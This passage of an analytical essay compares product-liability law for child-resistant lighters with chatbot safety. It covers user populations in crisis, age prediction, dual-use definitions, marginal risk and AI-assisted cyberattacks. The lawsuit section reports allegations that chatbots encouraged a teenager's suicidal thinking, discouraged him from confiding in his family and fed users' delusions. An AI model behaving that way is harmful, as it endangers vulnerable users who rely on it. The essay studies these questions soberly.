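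Caldwell (1992), the trial judge in *Griggs v. Bic Corp*, had made the same argument about matches, stoves and scissors, and feared that makers would become insurers of every child who got hold of their products. The facts suited the argument, because Kenneth had twice been caught trying to light matches or a lighter in the previous six months, and his mother had read the warnings on BIC's packaging.

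Other courts disagreed on the question. Hester listed rulings for the makers under Florida, Georgia, Illinois and Michigan law, and rulings that let families continue their lawsuits under Colorado, Ohio and New Hampshire law. The Illinois ruling treated a lighter as a simple tool with an obvious danger. The New Hampshire court noted that the danger of children playing with lighters was also obvious to the manufacturer.

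Newman's list is less alarming than it looks, because the negligence test already distinguishes between the tools on it. The test is whether a maker could protect foreseeable users at a reasonable cost, and for most tools the maker could not. A knife too dull to cut a child would also be too dull to cut a carrot. A lighter is different, because a stiff mechanism makes it harder for a child to use and it still lights cigarettes. The maker of an ordinary hammer would not be negligent either. A toddler can drop one on a foot, but nobody has found a cheap way to make a hammer that an adult can swing and a toddler can't lift.

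The worry about parents is harder to answer. If makers pay when parents are careless, careful parents pay more for lighters too. Rosenn left some room for this worry, since a jury could still find the Griggses' carelessness so extraordinary that BIC should not be held responsible for it. But a maker who knows that thousands of parents will leave lighters lying about can hardly call it extraordinary when one of them does. And the person hurt is often neither the parent nor the child with the lighter, as with Zachary, who was asleep.

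A better objection to leaving this to juries is that they decide one case at a time, years afterwards. The court ruled that Jerome's family could take their claim to trial thirteen years after the lighter that killed him was made. Makers need a numerical standard to know in advance how child-resistant a lighter has to be.

### Whether the rule survived

The rule about intended users rested on keeping negligence out of strict liability. Pennsylvania's highest court gave up that strict separation in 2014, when it overruled *Azzarello*, the 1978 decision on which Cappy had relied, in *Tincher v. Omega Flex*. An injured person can now prove that a design is defective by showing either that an ordinary consumer could not know about the danger and would not accept it, or that a reasonable person would think the risk outweighed the cost of precautions.

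The court did not say what this meant for intended users. Mundy (2023), in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, a case about a collapsing scaffold, noted that *Tincher* had neither approved nor disapproved earlier rulings on secondary questions. CLM's *Pennsylvania Product Liability Resources*, a guide for practitioners, suggests that the courts may now revisit the rule that makers are not strictly liable for unintended uses, even foreseeable ones. It also lists the intended user among the factors in deciding what a reasonable consumer expects. On that approach, being an unintended user would weaken an injured person's claim without automatically defeating it.

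Meanwhile, federal judges in Pennsylvania have continued to apply the rule. Tort Talk's *Summary Judgment Granted in Products Case Based Upon Intended User Analysis* (2018) describes a claim against Razor over a six-year-old's injury. The manual and the warning on the product said it was not for children under 12, so the judge held that the child was not an intended user. The judge added that foreseeable users like this child might still have a claim in negligence.

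The rule that only intended users count in strict liability becomes strange when makers apply it to adults. Josue Muniz, a temporary worker at a plastics firm, was holding a plastic sheet in place for a cutting machine when the sheet suddenly pulled back. His hand became stuck under a clamping bar, and the blade almost completely severed it. The manufacturer argued that he was not an intended user because his employer had trained him badly. Schmehl (2023), the judge in *Muniz v. Stober*, accepted the rule but refused to dismiss the case. He found "a degree of absurdity" in the manufacturer's argument, since Muniz's job was to cut plastic and the machine was made for that. A maker may be able to exclude six-year-olds by printing an age on the box, but it would be odd if it could also exclude every worker whose employer had skipped the training.

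The rule has therefore survived in practice, though its original justification has mostly gone.

### What happened when lighters had to resist children

Before the final ruling in the Phillips case, a regulator had already set a numerical standard for child resistance. Since 12 July 1994, disposable lighters made in or imported into the United States have had to be difficult for children under five to operate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for cigarette lighters* (2011) requires that at least 85% of a panel of children fail to operate the lighter. The child-resistant mechanism must also reset itself after each use, so that it still protects children if an adult forgets about it.

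CPSC's standard specifies a panel of 100 children between 42 and 51 months old, divided into three age groups. Each child gets a substitute lighter that has no fuel and makes a sound or shows a signal when the child works it. The child has five minutes to try. If the child fails, an adult demonstrates the normal way to work the lighter, and the child gets five more minutes.

The lighter passes if no more than ten of the 100 children succeed and fails if 19 or more do. If 11 to 18 succeed, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Findings* (2012), testers repeat the test with another 100 children, and the lighter passes if no more than 30 of the 200 succeed. Jerome was 28 months old, much younger than the test children, who are presumably near the top of the protected age range because they are harder to stop.

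This safety claim is nearly complete. It names the users, the conditions and the standard, and it allows for up to 30 children out of 200 being able to light the lighter. When CPSC announced the rule, its chairman, Jacqueline Jones-Smith, called the mechanism "merely a second line of defense" and warned parents not to be lulled into a sense of security.

In a 1990 trial that BIC commissioned, 200 households with young children tried child-resistant lighters, and the parents' concern about safety fell by more than a third. The child-resistant design more than offset this, because after a demonstration only 5% of the children could work the new lighters, compared with 38% for ordinary ones.

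Smith, Greene and Singh (2002), in *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard*, measured what happened in real homes. They compared fires started by children under five, whom the standard was meant to stop, with fires started by older children, whom it was not. They needed this comparison because the number of fires might have fallen after 1994 for other reasons, such as fewer people smoking. Fire departments around the country reported 113 fires from 1985 to 1987 and 375 from October 1997 to February 1999.

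Children under five had started 71% of the earlier fires and 48% of the later ones. That is about 2.4 fires by under-fives for every fire by an older child before the standard, and about 0.9 after it. The second figure is 0.38 times the first. Smith and colleagues adjusted this for changes in the number of children of each age and got 0.42, which means that fires by under-fives had fallen by 58% relative to fires by older children.

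They then applied this reduction to national figures for 1998:

| Outcome | Estimated number prevented in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Fires | 3,300 |
| Deaths | 100 |
| Injuries | 660 |
| Property loss | $52.5 million |

These figures are estimates of events that did not happen. If the 3,300 fires prevented were 58% of those that would otherwise have occurred, about 2,400 still occurred, so the second line of defence failed to stop many children.

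The comparison with older children is the study's main strength, but it could also introduce error. If the stiff mechanism also stopped some five- and six-year-olds, the older group's fires fell too, and the true effect was larger than 58%. If something else caused more fires among older children, the effect was smaller. Firefighters also had to distinguish play from arson, usually by whether the child seemed able to understand the consequences, which is harder to judge for an eight-year-old than for a toddler. The participating fire departments were not a random sample, and the first group of fires was small. Smith worked for the agency whose rule the study evaluated. These problems seem unlikely to account for the whole drop from 71% to 48%, though I would not put much weight on the exact number of deaths.

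The agency applied the standard to a tool that killed many people and had a cheap remedy. It did not extend the child-resistance requirement to blenders or the other items on Newman's list.

### A small share of a billion people

Children and people considering suicide also use chatbots, though the makers would rather not think of them as typical users.

OpenAI has published an estimate for the second group. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the company put the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent at about 0.15%. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026, it gave its number of weekly users as 1.2 billion. If the share has stayed the same,

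0.0015 × 1,200,000,000 = 1,800,000,

or about 1.8 million people a week.

For most products, 0.15% of users is a small number of people, but for ChatGPT it is a large one. Vaughan & Bushnell was making about two million hammers a year when Robert Chappuis was injured, and 0.15% of two million buyers is 3,000 people. ChatGPT has 600 times as many users every week, so the same share is 1.8 million people. If it handled 99 out of 100 of their conversations well, it would still handle about 18,000 people's conversations badly each week.

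The share used in this calculation is more than a year old, and ChatGPT's users may have changed as their number grew. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so a small difference in how it counts them could change the total a lot. The figure also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's despair. Some people who are already desperate turn to a chatbot because it is available at three in the morning, and some of them may be better off for it.

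But a company that has counted its users in crisis cannot say they were unforeseeable. Lighter makers could at least argue about how often toddlers got hold of their lighters.

### What the lawsuits allege

The best-known early case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old living in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become dependent on role-playing chatbots made by Character.AI, and that the company had designed its app in a way that was dangerous for children. Character.AI replied that it took users' safety seriously and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that its chatbots' output is speech protected by the Constitution.

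Commentators disagree about whether Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 order in Garcia's case held that a chatbot is a product. The question matters because strict liability applies to products and generally not to ideas. The order treats the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims concern defects in the app, such as failing to check users' ages, but it does not treat the ideas and expressions within the app as a product.

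A chatbot's design is harder to separate from its content than a book's binding is from its text. Garcia complained about what the characters said to her son. Conway answered that he could have had those conversations only because of the alleged defects in the app. That reasoning works well for a missing age check, but less well for a chatbot's tendency to flatter or to keep a conversation going, which is part of both the design and what the chatbot says.

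Conway was also not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She was ruling on whether the case could proceed, so she had to assume that the allegations were true. No jury tested them, because Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. By then Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters, which changed who its intended users were.

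In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking over several months, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. OpenAI denies causing his death. In its answer to the complaint, the company argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which prohibit under-18s from using it without a parent's consent and prohibit anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had been at risk long before he used it.

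OpenAI argues from its terms that Adam was the wrong user and that he put the tool to the wrong use. The first claim is weaker than it was for lighters. Nobody sold Cricket lighters to two-year-olds, but OpenAI's terms allow teenagers from 13 with a parent's permission, and the company has since added parental controls. A 16-year-old therefore needs at most a parent's permission to be an intended user.

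The second claim conflicts with California law, which generally holds makers responsible for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen. A contract term against using a chatbot for self-harm may deter a healthy person who is idly curious, but it is unlikely to stop someone in a crisis. The alleged warnings are a stronger defence, if OpenAI can prove them, because they concern what ChatGPT did. The family answers that a system that detected the danger so many times should have ended the conversation or brought in a person.

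Other families have brought similar cases in California, where courts are handling a group of them together. Of seven suits filed in November 2025, four were over suicides. Most of the people concerned were adults, and some plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had fed delusions in people with no history of mental illness. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to real-world support.

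Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

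These suits differ from the families' in an important way. A family has to connect a particular death to a particular design. The states are mainly attacking a safety claim, and they can argue that it was false for some of the people who heard it. "ChatGPT is safe" leaves the users unnamed, so a parent will naturally read it as covering a 14-year-old. (A suit over the shooting at Florida State University raises a different question, since the people hurt there were not the user.)

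### Finding out who is typing

A lighter can be designed to keep most small children from using it without anyone checking identification or keeping records. On one common design, the user has to press down a metal shield before turning the wheel, which takes more force than most small children have. A chatbot company has to find out users' ages some other way, because typing takes almost no strength and many ten-year-olds type better than older adults.

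A service can ask users their age, but some children lie. It can also require an identity document or a face scan, which is called age verification, or estimate age from how people use the service, which is called age prediction. OpenAI began using age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The system uses signals such as how old an account is and what times of day it is active. If a user's age is unclear, they get the restricted version for under-18s. An adult who is restricted by mistake can correct this with a selfie.

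Any such system makes two kinds of error, and reducing one usually increases the other. Suppose that one user in ten is under 18, and that a system correctly identifies 90% of the minors and 90% of the adults. (These figures are invented.) Among 1,000 users there are 100 minors and 900 adults:

| | Restricted version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minors | 90 | 10 |
| 900 adults | 90 | 810 |

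Half of the people in the restricted version are adults. With 1.2 billion users, 12 million minors would have the full version and 108 million adults would have the restricted one. A company could restrict more of those minors by treating more doubtful cases as children, but it would then restrict even more adults.

How much a restriction matters to adults depends on what it blocks. An adult loses little when a chatbot refuses to write a violent story, but if it won't discuss a miscarriage or an addiction, they may lose the only place where they were willing to raise the subject.

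Verifying users' ages produces fewer mistakes than predicting them, but it reduces everyone's privacy, including that of the adults whom the check is not meant to protect. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had been using to review disputes about age. Prediction avoids collecting documents from most people by studying their behaviour instead, which some of them may like even less.

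Age checks also protect only one of the two groups. Most of the people in the November 2025 suits were adults, and a perfect age check would have given those adults the full version of ChatGPT. A company could try to detect crisis as it detects age, and OpenAI already does to some extent, since it could not otherwise have produced its 0.15% figure. But unlike age, a person's mental state can change within days, so it isn't enough to check once when the user opens an account.

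### Imagining everyone who might send the same message

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training them, gives a method for cases in which Claude cannot find out who it is talking to. Claude is meant to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message in a given context, and to ask which response would be best for all of them together. Choosing a reply therefore amounts to setting a policy, because Claude will give much the same reply to everyone who sends those words.

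If 10,000 people asked the question from *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* about how much of a sleeping drug would be dangerous, most would be curious, nursing a sick relative or writing a novel. Some would have just found a child beside an open packet, and some would be thinking of taking the pills themselves. Stating only the dose would help the novelist but could kill someone who is thinking of suicide. Refusing to answer would keep the dose from that person but give the frightened parent no help. A better reply would treat any suspected overdose as an emergency, give the phone number for poison control, ask what has happened and offer support to anyone who is struggling. That would serve almost all of them reasonably well, though the novelist wouldn't get the exact dose.

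The method weighs each group by how much it stands to gain or lose as well as by its size, so the majority doesn't always decide the answer. The constitution says that some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would use the answer to hurt others. It also says that other requests are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could result.

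A careful lighter maker in 1985 would have considered everyone who might pick up a lighter, including three-year-olds. Most people who pick one up are adults who want to light something, and a designer who considered only them would have left out the child-resistant mechanism.

The designer's users were easier to identify than a model's, though. CPSC could count the fires and then test the product with 100 children, whereas a model has to infer who is asking. The overall share of users in crisis is a poor guide, because people who ask about dangerous doses are surely more likely to be in danger than people who ask for a recipe. Underestimating how many of them are in danger will make the model's answers reckless, while overestimating it will make the model treat every nurse who asks as if she were at risk. A company could improve the estimate by studying who sends such messages and what they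 do next, with proper protection for privacy.

The method is also easy to apply too narrowly, by considering who might have sent each message on its own. A question about medicines may come from almost anyone when it opens a conversation. If the same user wrote an hour earlier that life was not worth living, the question is much less likely to come from a curious novelist. Adam Raine's parents allege that their son's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months. If that is right, his earlier messages had narrowed the range of users ChatGPT needed to allow for almost to one person.

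## Weighing good and bad uses of a dual-use, general-purpose tool

Anthropic wants Claude to consider everyone who might send a particular message. A company deciding whether to release a model has to make a similar judgment about all the messages people might send it. Most uses will be harmless or good, but a few could be terrible, and the company can't easily sell a model that allows the good uses without also allowing the terrible ones.

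### Two meanings of "dual-use"

The term "dual-use" has two senses. The older one comes from arms control. According to Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful uses. Export law still uses this sense. The EU's export regulation, quoted in Hähnel's *Conceptualizing dual use* (2024), covers items "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". In the wider sense, common in ethics, a dual-use tool can be used for both good and serious harm, whether or not the use is military.

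The two senses can lead to different judgments. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, imagine a drug supplier that releases a germ so that sick people will buy its medicine. That use is harmful but not military. An army that studies the same germ to protect people from an attack has a military purpose that may be good. Righetti and Boulanin also note that military use is not necessarily misuse. Ukrainian drone makers build attack drones with Betaflight, a free flight-control program, and whether that is a bad use depends on what one thinks of Ukraine's defence. The wider sense is more useful for judging safety because a civilian can do as much harm as a soldier.

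### A definition that leaves out hammers

In the wider sense, hammers, scissors, cars and kitchen knives are all dual-use. The export sense doesn't obviously exclude hammers either, since armies use them too. Export law avoids the problem by listing the items it controls. Hähnel objects that no list is ever complete, and that potential danger can't be enough reason to list an item, because knives and computers would then qualify. In 2024 the EU's list did not yet include AI technologies.

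The bioethicist Resnik (2008), in *What is "Dual Use" Research?*, asked for a definition that was neither too narrow nor too wide. One limited to dangerous microbes and chemicals would miss a 2005 paper that used mathematics to model an attack on the American milk supply. The US health department asked the journal not to publish the paper, but the editors went ahead because they thought it would help public health agencies more than terrorists. A definition that is too wide would burden harmless research with excessive paperwork.

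The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had defined dual-use research of concern as research that people could reasonably anticipate others misapplying to pose a threat. Resnik did not offer another definition, but showed that this one lacked thresholds for the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the threat. Resnik asked whether a 5% chance of misuse was enough, or only a 10% chance, and whether a threat meant one death or a hundred.

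Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, took up the challenge. On Forge's definition, a piece of knowledge, a technology or an object is dual-use in either of two cases:

- There is a sufficiently high risk that people can use it to design or produce a weapon.
- There is a sufficiently great threat that they can use it in an improvised weapon.

In both cases, an item is dual-use only if weapons are not its main or intended purpose. Nerve gas is therefore not dual-use, and since it has no good use to protect, governments should lock it up.

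Forge uses "threat" to mean that some group intends to do harm. Threats vary with time and place, so the same object can be dual-use in one country and not in another. In a footnote, Forge suggests that scissors are dual-use between airport security and the exit from baggage claim.

A hammer would presumably count as dual-use in the same part of the airport. Elsewhere it does not, although people do kill one another with hammers. Forge thinks there is no point in classifying objects that are so common and widely useful that nobody could control their supply. That is sensible, but it means hammers are left out partly because governments can't restrict them, which is unrelated to how dangerous they are.

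Pathogen experiments fit the definition better. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had altered the mousepox virus, hoping to control mouse plagues by making mice infertile. They accidentally produced a virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Miller and Selgelid describe the fear that somebody could alter smallpox in the same way. The scientists did not intend to make a weapon, so their research was dual-use if the risk of someone making one was high enough.

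A language model also passes the test of intention, since its developer sells it for other purposes. Whether it is dual-use then depends on what counts as a "sufficiently high" risk, and Forge gives no number. People will disagree about this if they disagree about whether models give weapon makers real help or only repeat what is in the library. This does answer part of Resnik's challenge, because they can investigate how much models help.

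Forge's definition also limits bad uses to weapons, because a wider range would be more controversial. This leaves out much of what people fear from AI, such as fraud and fake intimate images, which do serious harm without being weapons. Williams-Jones gives a similar example in *When Intent Isn't Enough*: apps that traced infections during the Covid-19 pandemic raised concerns about long-term surveillance. For AI systems, the wider range seems necessary, with a threshold of serious harm to exclude hammers and scissors.

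### The dual-use dilemma

Miller and Selgelid use the mousepox case to explain what they call the dual-use dilemma. The scientists should have done the research because it might have led to a way of controlling mice, but they should not have done it because somebody might use it to make smallpox resistant to vaccines. The scientists wanted only a good outcome, and the dilemma arises from what other people might do. Governments face it too, since they can fund such research or stop it.

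In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas doubts that people often face a strict choice between two options. A scientist can, for example, publish a result without the method, or share the method only with certain readers. But having more options doesn't remove the dual-use problem if the ones that help honest readers most also help attackers most.

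### Dual-use and general-purpose

A tool can be dual-use without being general-purpose. The mousepox result was useful to a few specialists and dangerous in the hands of a few others. Paper is general-purpose, but being able to write a ransom note on it doesn't make it dual-use. A language model is both dual-use and general-purpose, which makes its good and bad uses harder to weigh in two ways.

The good and bad uses of a general-purpose tool are hard to weigh partly because nobody can list them all. A committee could list the possible uses of the mousepox result on a single page, but a language model's developer has to estimate uses from samples of what users do, and some of the worst may not have occurred to anyone yet. Hähnel adds that new AI technologies are almost capable of creating new dual-use problems by themselves. For instance, a model that helps chemists design molecules may help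 them design one that is itself dual-use.

The other difficulty is that stopping a project or tool also means losing its benefits. If a government had stopped the mousepox project, Australia would have lost one possible way of controlling mice, but stopping a language model because of one dangerous use would also stop people from using it for homework, translation and writing computer programs.

### Why the bad use is hard to remove

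A hammer drives nails because it concentrates the force of a swing on a small piece of hard steel, and it breaks bones for the same reason. A hammer with a soft rubber head would make a poor weapon, but it wouldn't drive nails either.

Software can be dual-use too. Companies run programs that search their own networks for weak passwords and other ways in. An intruder can use such a program to find the same weaknesses, and a version too limited to help the intruder would be useless to the company's staff as well.

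The more good uses depend on a feature, the more a maker loses by removing it. Nearly all of a chatbot's users benefit from its fluent writing, and so do fraudsters who used to give themselves away with clumsy emails. A developer who removed the fluency would have no product. Very few users need detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, so a developer loses much less by removing it. Some vaccine researchers would still lose something useful, unless the developer gave them special access.

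### Adding up the good and the bad

Douglas proposes starting with expected value, which risk analysts use for harms, and counting benefits as well. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the possible outcomes of each option.
2. Combine them into possible states of the world.
3. Give each state a value and a probability.
4. Multiply the value by the probability, and add up the results for each option.
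5. Choose the option with the highest total.

In Douglas's example, a scientist could investigate how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. Douglas assumes that nobody else will make the discovery and that nothing else matters to the decision.

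| State of the world | Probability | Lives saved or lost | Probability × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 0.475 | +5,000 | +2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 0.025 | −100,000 | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | 0.025 | −95,000 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | −2,500 |

The project has an expected cost of 2,500 lives, and doing nothing costs none, so the scientist should not go ahead.

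The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. In this example, the two options are equally good if the chance of an attack is 2.5%, so a scientist who estimates it at 2% should start work and one who estimates it at 3% should not. It is hard to imagine evidence that would show which estimate was right.

Douglas accepts that such figures are an imperfect guide and that people who estimate them are prone to bias. They exaggerate dangers they can easily picture, underestimate harm to very large numbers of people and favour themselves. This last bias matters when a company estimates the risks of its own product. But Douglas points out that deciding by intuition does not avoid bias and may make it worse, because the assumptions are hidden. The calculation above at least shows that people should be arguing about the chance of an attack.

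Rare disasters are harder to weigh. Suppose a discovery is equally likely to produce something worth 100 or something worth −100. Its expected value is zero, the same as leaving it alone, but many people would leave it alone to rule out the bad result. Douglas suggests that anyone who thinks this choice is rational can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In the flu example, a scientist who counted each death in an attack twice would go ahead only if the chance of an attack were below 1.25%.

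Simpler methods can obscure the risk of rare disasters. Righetti and Boulanin give an example of a risk matrix, a grid that scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the scores. An unlikely catastrophe (1 × 3) and a likely nuisance (3 × 1) both score 3. The estimated likelihood of a very unlikely catastrophe may also be badly wrong, which is why a good engineer would fit lifeboats even on an "unsinkable" ship.

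A total also does not show who gains and who loses, as in Hansson's example of the gas leak. The vaccine may save people in one country while the attack kills people in another. Forge, in another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's book, argues that only benefits that prevent harm can help justify research that could lead to weapons. By that rule, a language model's help with diagnosing illnesses could be weighed against the risk of a weapon, but its help with advertising slogans could not.

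This is an attractive rule for a laboratory with one project to defend. It is awkward for a general-purpose tool, because the developer releases the diagnoses and the slogans together. The rule would still change the calculation, since the developer would have to leave most of what people enjoy about the tool out of the total. (Douglas also considers giving less weight to harms that a scientist foresees but doesn't intend, an idea related to the doctrine of double effect.)

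### A few attackers among a billion users

Suppose that one user in ten million is a capable attacker, meaning someone who wants to do serious damage with the tool and knows how. This figure is invented, as are the sums of money below. A brand of hammer with a million owners would have on average

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.1 attackers,

or one for every ten such brands. A service with 1.2 billion users, as many as ChatGPT had each week in September 2026, would have

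1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 120 attackers.

It is tempting to conclude that the service is 1,200 times as bad as the hammer. But it also has 1,200 times as many users to benefit from it. If each user gains $20 a year from either tool, the hammer is worth $20 million a year to its owners and the service is worth $24 billion to its users. In general,

net benefit = N × (b − a × D),

where N is the number of users, b is the benefit to each of them, a is the share who are attackers and D is the average damage that each attacker does in a year. Since N multiplies both the benefit and the damage, adding users can't change which is larger. The verdict changes when D equals b ÷ a, which here is $20 × 10,000,000, or $200 million.

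| Average damage per attacker | Damage from 120 attackers | Benefit to all users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.12 billion | $24 billion | +$23.88 billion |
| $100 million | $12 billion | $24 billion | +$12 billion |
| $200 million | $24 billion | $24 billion | 0 |
| $1 billion | $120 billion | $24 billion | −$96 billion |

The hammer has the same turning point, but the most important difference between the two tools is how much damage one person can do with them. Someone with a hammer is unlikely to do $200 million of damage because a hammer hits one thing at a time, whereas someone with the right software can attack thousands of organisations in a night without leaving home.

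The share of attackers matters just as much. If it rises to one user in a million, the turning point falls to $20 million. A chatbot can increase that share by teaching people who want to do damage but don't know how, while a hammer does little to change it because people already know how to hit things.

The number of users does affect how confident a maker can be that none of them is an attacker. With an average of 0.1 attackers, the chance that the hammer has any is a little under 10%, so it may well never have one. The service is practically certain to have some, so its developer can't treat an attack as bad luck. Anyone who gives extra weight to catastrophes also has to consider that just one of the 120 attackers could cause a catastrophe.

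In the row where total gains equal total losses, more than a billion people each gain $20 and the victims lose a total of $24 billion. Keating, who puts avoiding serious injury ahead of providing ordinary benefits, would presumably reject that exchange if the victims' losses included their lives or health.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The table blames the service for all the damage that the attackers do, but some of them would have done it anyway. A burglar who can't buy a hammer may use a brick. What a decision-maker needs to know is the marginal risk, the risk that a tool adds beyond what people could already do without it:

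marginal risk = expected harm with the tool − expected harm without it.

Douglas's flu example avoided this complication by assuming that nobody else would make the discovery. Douglas notes that in real cases somebody else might, so the scientist is exchanging one gamble for another.

To calculate the second half of the formula, one has to imagine the world without the tool, and this imagined world is called the baseline. Suppose that each of the 120 attackers makes one attempt to cause $1 billion of damage, and that the service gives them a 10% chance of success. That averages $100 million per attacker, as in the second row of the last table. The expected harm with the service is then $12 billion. How much of it the service adds depends on what the attackers, and everybody else, would otherwise use. (These figures are invented too.)

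| What people would use instead | Attacker's chance of success without the service | Harm the service adds | Benefit the service adds | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | $10.8 billion | $24 billion | +$13.2 billion |
| A search engine | 4% | $7.2 billion | $14.4 billion | +$7.2 billion |
| A similar rival model | 9% | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | +$1.2 billion |
| A rival model with better safeguards | 5% | $6 billion | $2.4 billion | −$3.6 billion |

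The service is the same in every row, but its marginal risk ranges from $1.2 billion to $10.8 billion depending on what it is compared with. Someone can make it look harmless by comparing it with a similar rival, or dangerous by comparing it with nothing.

A developer who counts a tool's harms for less because attackers could get the same help elsewhere should also count its benefits for less, because honest users could get that help elsewhere too. People often apply the baseline only to the harms, which makes almost any release look worthwhile. In the last row, which applies it to both, honest users gain little from the new service, while attackers gain a way round the rival's safeguards.

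The right baseline depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to allow language models at all should compare a world with them to a world without them. A company deciding whether to release one more model should compare it with what people would otherwise use, which in December 2026 is usually another model.

Attackers also need more than knowledge. Miller and Selgelid report that the smallpox virus officially exists in only two secure facilities. Instructions for altering the virus would be of little use to someone who couldn't get it, but they could greatly help someone who had everything else. Averaging a tool's effect over all attackers can therefore hide the few who could carry out an attack only with its help.

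### When small increments add up

When many developers use marginal risk to judge their releases, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose nine companies release models one after another, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the previous model. With the figures above, each release adds $1.2 billion of expected harm. If a regulator allows any release that adds less than $2 billion, all nine pass, even though together they raise the chance from 1% to 10% and add $10.8 billion of expected harm.

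Each company can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, because each takes the previous model as its baseline. Two possible remedies are to also compare every release with the models available on a fixed date, or to limit the total difference that all the releases make. The ninth company could object that it is being restricted because of what the other eight did, and that holding back would achieve nothing if a tenth company was about to release a similar model.

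That last reply may be correct for one company acting alone. But all nine could have given it, and if all nine had held back, the increase would not have happened. Marginal risk may still be the right measure for a single decision, but somebody has to add up the effects of all the decisions, and no single company is in a position to do that.

### What AI adds to misuse so far

Computer attacks provide the best recent evidence. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. According to *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, the attackers combined software meant for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They knocked out some victims' services and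 broke into the systems of others.

The attackers exploited only old weaknesses. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes how their programs looked for systems that anyone could reach from the internet and tried lists of easily guessed passwords. But the attacks had become faster and cheaper, and the NCSC warned that attackers could now find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years.

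AI can add considerable risk even if it gives attackers no new methods, because it can make existing ones cheaper. Suppose an attacker has $1,000, each attempt to break into a network costs $100, and one network in a hundred has a weak password. The attacker can try ten networks and will break into 0.1 networks on average. If AI cuts the cost to $1 per attempt, the attacker can use the same method on a thousand networks and will break into ten on average, a hundred times as many.

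However, the NCSC's finding does not measure marginal risk. It rests on incidents that organisations reported, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. It also does not show how much any one model contributed, because an attacker who lost access to one cheap open model could switch to another.

The NCSC's annual report is consistent with this. It covers the year to August 2026, so it ends just before the rise. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives its figures. The centre received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as deceptive emails or the misuse of a valid account. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, says in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for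 UK firms* that the danger comes from weaknesses organisations have tolerated "for far too long", which attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale.

The evidence about biological weapons is thinner. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that several developers had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. This is much weaker evidence than a finding that the models would help, but in this field nobody can wait until there are incidents to count. The report also described it as uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in computer security.

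### Defenders use the same tool

Marginal risk can be negative, because a tool that helps attackers may help their targets more. In the earlier example, the service gave each attacker a 10% chance of success. If defenders used the same service to close enough gaps to cut that chance to 0.5%, attackers would succeed less often than they did before the service existed.

*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, introduces joint proposals with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which include using AI to strengthen systems before an attack and to detect threats sooner. In its assessment of AI's effect on cyber threats up to 2027, the NCSC judged that capable open models would probably make it easier to build tools for both defence and attack.

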